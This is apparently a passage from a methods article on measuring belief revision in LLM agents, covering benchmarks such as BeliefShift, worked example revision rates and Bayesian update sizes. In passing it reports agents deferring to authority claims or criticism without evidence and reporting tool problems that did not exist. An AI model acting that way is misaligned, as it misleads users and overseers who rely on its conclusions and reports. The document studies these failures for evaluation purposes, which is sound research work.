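The model's confidence was almost exactly right when it received no advice and its first answer was hidden. Seeing its first answer, still without advice, made it far too confident, and it never switched. Opposing advice with the first answer hidden made it far too unsure. When it saw both its first answer and opposing advice, the two errors largely cancelled out, and its confidence looked almost reasonable. Most conversations are like this last case, so an ordinary test could easily miss both errors.

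The oversensitivity is clearest when the advice is nearly worthless. Under Bayes's rule, an agent choosing between two options should keep its first choice if its confidence in that choice is higher than the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence needed to keep the first choice, by Bayes's rule | Confidence at which Gemma kept it more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
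| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually followed advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, unless its own confidence was above 77%. This result comes from runs with the first choice hidden, where the model sometimes switched even without advice, so the advice didn't cause every switch.

When the researchers replaced Gemma's answer to a trivial question about which of two numbers was even with the wrong one, it changed that answer in 74.5% of cases, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it saw. It clung to a visible answer only when it took the answer to be its own. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model of similar size, Gemma switched 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which was not a significant difference. Attachment to its own answers therefore probably doesn't explain why a model playing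 a doctor in the medical simulation followed notes that others had written.

An agent that has written "four minutes" in its own report may therefore be too sure of the figure while nobody objects, then lose too much confidence when a manager says it looks wrong. GPT-4o also showed both tendencies. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may teach models to defer to criticism, but they didn't test this. Asking the agent how sure it is may not help much, because *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) argues that a model's stated confidence reflects how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is right.

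### BeliefShift's Evidence Sensitivity Index

Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, combine warranted and unwarranted changes in one number, the Evidence Sensitivity Index (ESI):

ESI = share of sessions with new evidence in which the model updates − share of sessions without new evidence in which it updates

The score is the fraction of sessions with evidence in which the agent updates, minus the same fraction for sessions without evidence. An agent that always updates scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that never updates also scores 0. An agent scores +0.7 if it updates in 90% of sessions with evidence and 20% of sessions without it. A negative score means the agent updates more often without evidence than with it.

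BeliefShift tracks users' changing beliefs, not the model's own conclusions. It has 2,400 written or simulated histories, each with 10 to 50 conversations about health, politics, personal values or products. After each conversation, the model estimates the user's views on several scales from −1 to +1, and a change counts as an update if the estimates, taken together, move by a distance of more than 0.15. If a user reads a misleading article and decides that a vaccine is useless, the model should record her new view without adopting it, so a model could score +1 without ever revising a conclusion of its own.

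Myakala and colleagues tested seven models from around 2024. When the models could retrieve earlier conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored +0.63, GPT-4o +0.42 and the small LLaMA-3 8B +0.19. The researchers conclude that, in every model, following real changes trades off against resisting drift, which means changing an answer without evidence. Their separate scores for the two abilities support this mainly for GPT-4o, which was the best of the seven at following changes and the second worst at resisting drift. Among the other six, the models that followed changes better generally resisted drift better too.

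The formula would work equally well for an agent's own conclusions, but it has two flaws. It counts any change of belief, even one in the wrong direction, so an agent that responded to the 47-minute log by reporting two minutes would get full credit. It also gives the same score of +0.4 to two agents with different problems. One updates in 90% of cases with evidence and 50% without, so it changes half of the answers it should have kept. The other updates in 40% of cases with evidence and never without, so it misses 60% of the corrections it should have made.

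## How the measures compare and how to compute a revision rate

BeliefShift's index penalises an agent for changing its answer without evidence. Many other measures don't, and they also differ in how they detect a belief and which cases they count. Two revision rates of 40% may therefore not be comparable if they come from different measures. The table compares the main measures, including those from the trace study *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García et al., 2026).

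| Study | What reveals the belief | What triggers a revision | Cases in the denominator | Is unwarranted change penalised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, aiming-lab | Selected statements and file checks | New messages and files | All rounds, in the published scores | Partly, through one false conflict per scenario |
| BeliefTrack, Xu and colleagues | A list of surviving hypotheses | An announced correction | All correction cases, with one bad run in three counting as failure | Yes, through Failed Stay and Failed Isolation |
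| DeReLab, Sadhu and colleagues | "Yes", "no" or "unknown" | A new fact | Turns that follow a "yes" from the model | Not in the bias gap |
| *AGM-Bench* | Claims kept or dropped | A claim the model must accept | Synthetic scenarios | Yes, through Inclusion and Preservation |
| Medical case, Moore and colleagues | Answers to questions between appointments | Notes, test results and challenges | Replays of one case | No, because no diagnosis counts as correct |
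| Chemistry, Akke and colleagues | Probabilities inferred from reasoning and choices | New experimental results | All rounds | Yes, as excess movement |
| Altered gene data, Zhang and Li | A multiple-choice answer | Removed or reversed data | All questions | Checked with shuffled data, but not part of the score |
| *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* | The final answer and any acknowledgement | A false tool result | Runs that succeeded before the alteration | No |
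| Traces, Ríos-García and colleagues | Labels on the agent's steps | Evidence linked to a new hypothesis | All annotated traces | No |
| Failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues | Statements and actions in the trace | Evidence against an error | Failed runs that contain such evidence | No |
| BeliefShift, Myakala and colleagues | Estimates of a user's views | New evidence in a conversation | Sessions with and without evidence, separately | Yes, by subtraction |

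When the denominator includes every trace, the mix of tasks affects the result. Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents ignored evidence in 82% of traces from routine workflows, 66% of those that called for strategic reasoning and 60% of those that required testing hypotheses. The same agents would therefore ignore evidence in a higher percentage of traces on a benchmark with a larger share of workflow tasks.

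A measure can also miss beliefs that an agent never writes down. A rate based on written beliefs would be zero for Takahara and Mizoguchi's planning agent even if it had revised its beliefs. Asking an agent directly about its beliefs, as Moore and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

DeReLab shows why the last column matters. When a new fact concerned a neighbouring branch of the tree and so didn't affect the correct answer, GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B wrongly changed their answers less than 1% of the time, compared with 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. Although the first two models look equally good on this measure, in default reasoning Gemma-4-31B handled most contrary facts correctly and GPT-5.1 almost none.

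### A worked revision rate

This example uses invented numbers. A test has 100 cases in which an update overturns the earlier answer, as the monitoring log overturns "four minutes". Before the update, the agent gave the earlier answer in 80 of them.

| What the agent does after the update | Cases |
|---|---|
| States the new conclusion and withdraws the old one | 33 |
| States both | 15 |
| Moves to another wrong answer | 8 |
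| Does not move | 24 |
| Total | 80 |

In the other 20 cases, the agent had not given the old answer, so it had nothing to withdraw. It ended with the correct answer in 17 of them. These counts can yield four different headline figures.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | (33 + 15 + 17) / 100 | 65% |
| Changed | (33 + 15 + 8) / 80 | 70% |
| States the new conclusion | (33 + 15) / 80 | 60% |
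| Revised | 33 / 80 | 41% |

A grader who only looks for "47" would accept the 15 reports that contain both figures, which gives the 65% accuracy. Rejecting those reports would lower it to 50%. The 70% includes eight cases in which the agent replaced one error with another. Only the 41% measures revision as defined in this subject, and the gap between 60% and 41% is due to accumulation.

The test also needs cases in which the agent should keep its answer. Suppose the agent gives 90 correct answers, receives an irrelevant update after each one, and then changes nine of the answers. Its rate of unwarranted change is 9/90, or 10%.

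The two rates should appear side by side, because how much each matters depends on how often real updates contradict the agent's conclusions. Suppose that in daily use, 50 of every 1,000 updates overturn a conclusion the agent holds, and the other 950 are irrelevant to a conclusion that is correct. At these rates, the agent would properly revise about 21 wrong conclusions and abandon 95 right ones.

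*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both sides of this trade-off, giving recovered errors and newly introduced errors as shares of all questions. Its method passes uncertain answers from one agent to another, which revises them as evidence arrives. On one set of yes/no questions, a version that kept part of the inherited information fixed recovered slightly more errors than the full method but introduced substantially more, so counting only recoveries would have ranked the worse version higher.

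The samples are small, so the rates are imprecise. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 31% to 52% for the revision rate and from 5% to 18% for unwarranted change. Both intervals assume that the cases are independent. If several cases come from the same scenario, researchers should resample whole scenarios instead, which usually gives wider intervals.

Researchers must also decide what counts as withdrawing a conclusion. In this example, the old figure counts as withdrawn if the agent's current report no longer relies on that figure, whether or not the agent admits a mistake. Requiring an admission would miss some corrections. *When Tools Lie* (2026), a study of mathematical agents that receive false tool results, notes that some agents fix an answer by silently recomputing it.

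The definition of an acknowledgement can change the results considerably. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, sorted 279 runs into complete recoveries, corrections without full recovery, and rejections. A stricter reading counted only what the agent acknowledged in its last message and ignored handovers to a human. This reduced corrections without full recovery from 64 to 34 and raised rejections from 122 to 151, while complete recoveries stayed at 93. Publishing the count in every category, as in the first table of this example, lets readers apply their own definition.

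### Successful runs, failed runs and all runs

The same 80 cases give very different results if researchers look only at successful runs or only at failed ones. A run is successful here if its final report contains the new conclusion.

| Runs examined | Revised | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 33 / 80 = 41% | How often the agent revises a contradicted conclusion |
| The 48 that succeeded | 33 / 48 = 69% | How often a right answer comes without the old claim still attached |
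| The 32 that failed | 0 / 32 = 0% | What the agent did when it went wrong |

The successful runs are useful to someone who relies on the agent's finished reports, since 31% of them still contain a claim the agent should have dropped. The failed runs help a developer decide what to fix. In 24 of the 32, the agent kept its old answer, and in the other eight it switched to a different wrong one. Neither sample gives the agent's revision rate. Dividing by all 190 test cases doesn't give it either, because 110 of them had no old conclusion to withdraw, and including them would lower the rate to 17%.

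Selecting runs by what happened before the contrary evidence arrived is less of a problem. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* started from runs that had succeeded on unaltered evidence, so its recovery rates describe tasks the agent could already do. The 80 cases in the example were also selected this way.

### Giving all the evidence to a fresh copy

An agent may fail after an update because the question is hard, rather than because it sticks to its earlier answer. To tell which, researchers can give a fresh copy of the agent all the evidence at once, without the earlier answer. If the fresh copy also fails, an earlier answer can't be the reason.

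Suppose fresh copies state the new conclusion in 72 of the 80 invented cases, or 90%, while the original agent did so in 60%. Working in stages then lowered the original agent's share by 30 percentage points. The other 10 points of its 40-point shortfall reflect questions that were too hard in either format. The comparison has to use the share of cases with the new conclusion, not the revision rate, because a fresh copy has no earlier conclusion to withdraw.

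Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, used a controlled version of this test. They asked four open-weight models difficult search questions without documents and kept each model's wrong answers. They then gave the models passages that contained the right answer. In some runs the passages appeared alone, and in others they followed a message in which the assistant confidently gave that wrong answer. The passages and their order were identical in both conditions.

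The earlier answer lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 percentage points. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. That version changed both the speaker and the wording, so we can't tell which caused the extra drop. When gpt-oss lost a right answer this way, it declined to answer more often than it repeated the wrong one. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would have made those non-answers look like stubbornness.

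Laban and Hayashi's comparison of one message with several is a looser version of the same control. It changes both the number of messages and whether earlier answers are present, so it is closer to the conditions an agent works in but harder to interpret.

In Pagadala and colleagues' search experiments, agents failed in other ways that can look like a failure to revise. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of relevant documents found by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only about half a point, with an interval from −5.0 to 6.0. Putting the decisive passage directly into the model's input raised accuracy much more, by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with an uninformative passage. Even with that passage, in 19 of 51 runs Nemotron kept searching until its budget ran out and never gave an answer.

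The experiment also shows why revision rates are hard to compare between agents. Each model could be tested only on questions it had first answered wrong, which left 285 for Qwen3.5 and 542 for Gemma. If a stronger agent makes early mistakes only on hard questions, its revision rate comes from a harder set. Comparing agents only on the questions that both got wrong removes this difference but shrinks the sample.

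### Repeating runs and varying the evidence

Agents often behave differently on identical tasks. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which put faults into agents' tools, two runs without any fault agreed only 63.3% of the time. If researchers run an agent once with an update and once without, the update may therefore not be the cause of a difference between the two runs. In 26.8% of trials, the agents also reported problems that didn't exist, which makes their 58.8% rate of noticing well-formed but false results less impressive.

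Repeated runs can also show the difference between what an agent can do and what it does reliably. Laban and Hayashi compared each model's best and worst results on the same task. Spreading a task over several messages lowered the best results only slightly but greatly widened the gap between the two. In the outage case, an agent that revises in five runs out of ten needs a different remedy from one that never revises. A report should therefore give both the average revision rate and the share of cases in which the agent revised every time.

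To test for anchoring, researchers can reverse the order of the evidence. The agent should end with the same figure either way, provided the order doesn't indicate which source is more recent or reliable. DeReLab's generator lets researchers control this order, so they can, for example, place a contrary fact early and check whether the model restores its conclusion when support arrives later.

The test should also vary the reliability of the source. If "47 minutes" comes from a monitoring log in half the cases and from a colleague's vague memory in the other half, a sensible agent will revise more often when the figure comes from the log. The test needs to vary the tone of the message separately from its reliability. In BeliefTrack, claims of authority caused more Failed Isolations than flattery or time pressure did, although none of these remarks contained evidence.

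Researchers should also record whether the agent checked the conflicting evidence. *When Tools Lie* splits the success rate accordingly:

P(success) = P(check) × P(success | check) + P(no check) × P(success | no check)

In one configuration, agents checked in 37 of 54 trials and succeeded in all 37, but they succeeded in only 6 of the 17 trials without a check. The overall success rate was therefore 43/54, or 80%, and nearly all the possible improvement would come from getting agents to check. Some apparent corrections require no insight. In 11 of 55 trials of another configuration, the agent repeated the tool call and received the true value because the fault was temporary.

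### Dependent conclusions and later actions

Asking the agent how long the outage lasted doesn't show whether it reconsidered the refund. Suppose in 11 of the 33 hypothetical revisions, the agent still denies a refund solely because of the four-minute figure. Then it has revised its conclusion and everything that depended on it in only 22 of 80 cases, or 27.5%.

These leftovers may not appear immediately. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) compared clean runs of scientific tasks with runs that researchers had disturbed partway through. Some disturbances had no visible effect for several turns, until the agent reused the affected information. Of the effects that lasted beyond the turn where they first appeared, only 17.1% disappeared by the end. A test should therefore include questions well after the update, and those questions should test what followed from the old conclusion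 rather than whether the agent can repeat the new figure.

*BayesBench* (Samanta et al., 2026) tested seven models and found that their belief updates sometimes matched Bayes's rule, but that the improved beliefs didn't reliably improve predictions that depended on them.

An agent may also make a decision before the news arrives and carry it out afterwards. If it has scheduled an email denying the refund, the email has to be correct when it goes out, not just when the agent wrote it. In controlled tests, *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) found that giving agents current information when they decide is not enough if the facts later change. It recommends recording what each decision depends on, updating the decision with relevant news until it can no longer be changed, and checking it again when it takes effect. For a revision test, this means inspecting the emails the agent sends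 as well as its final report.

Experiments can also vary the delay before a correction. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* controls how many actions an agent takes between reading out-of-date information and attempting to recover. It compares each recovery attempt with continuing from the same point without one, which shows when an attempt makes things worse.

### How far the belief moved

Counting changed answers treats a small change of confidence that crosses 50% like a complete reversal. It also ignores large changes that don't cross the line. If researchers know the likelihood ratio of the evidence, they can compare the size of the agent's update with the size Bayes's rule requires:

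relative size = (log of new odds − log of old odds) / log of likelihood ratio

A value of 1 means the agent updated by the correct amount, a value between 0 and 1 means it updated too little, and a value above 1 means it updated too much. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that the outage was short and drops to 40% after any contrary evidence, strong or weak.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Belief by Bayes's rule | Agent's belief | Relative size |
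|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring log | 1/18 | 18% | 40% | 0.62 |
| Vague remark | 2/3 | 73% | 40% | 4.4 |

The agent changes its answer both times, so its rate of change is 100%. But it reacts too little to the log and far too much to the remark. After the remark, it should still have believed that the outage was short.

Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* found something close to this pattern in two-player poker. It compared 1,084 of Llama-3.1-70B's beliefs about hands with two references, one that used only the cards and one that also applied Bayes's rule to the opponent's actions. The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the updates the evidence called for was only about 0.06, so the evidence explained less than 1% of the variation in the updates. Counting how often the model changed its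 beliefs would have made it look responsive.

The model's beliefs also stayed slightly closer to the reference that ignored the opponent's actions. It gave weak "trash" hands a 17% probability, while the Bayesian reference gave them 66%. A model can make large updates and still have a wrong overall picture if most of the updates go in the wrong direction. However, the study covers one older model, and random error in the stated probabilities would weaken the correlation and make the updates look larger. Akke and colleagues' correction for noisy readings addresses a similar problem.

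Outside games and invented examples, researchers rarely know the likelihood ratio. If they know the right answer, they can track the probability the model gives it at each step. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* does this in Twenty Questions, using the logarithm of the probability. This method requires access to the model's probabilities. A drop in the probability isn't necessarily a mistake, since a rational agent should become less sure of the right answer when it receives misleading evidence.

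### When there is no agreed answer

A revision rate is reliable only if the test's designers are right about which answers should change. They can be wrong even in artificial scenarios, and ClawArena's validation found 37 specification errors before the evaluation began. In the medical case, experts disagree on the answer.

Leaving out disputed cases helps, but the result depends on which cases are removed. If experts dispute eight of the 80 invented cases, the revision rate in the remaining 72 could be from 35%, if the agent had revised in all eight, to 46%, if it had revised in none. Experts who disagree about the final answer may still agree that a test result should make a diagnosis less likely. Researchers can then check whether the agent's confidence in that diagnosis fell. They should also read the explanations in the 24 cases where the agent didn't move, in case it had a good reason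 to distrust the update.

Sometimes the right response is to suspend judgement, for example when two equally reliable logs disagree. A test needs cases like this, with "the evidence doesn't settle it" as the correct answer. When an update does establish a new conclusion, an agent that only withdraws the old one does better than one that keeps it, so withdrawal without replacement should be a separate scoring category.

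Pagadala and colleagues' results show how much models differ in this respect. The table gives the percentage of responses in which each model said it couldn't answer, both when the supplied passages contained the right answer and when they didn't.

| Model | Passages without the answer | Passages with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 57.8 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 41.8 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss | 31.9 | 2.4 |
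| Nemotron | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Gemma usually suspended judgement when the passages didn't help and almost never when they did. Nemotron gave an answer almost every time, although it had already got all of these questions wrong without documents. An agent that crashes or runs out of time also gives no answer, as Qwen3.5 did in about 10% of responses without useful passages. Researchers should count those failures separately from deliberate abstentions.
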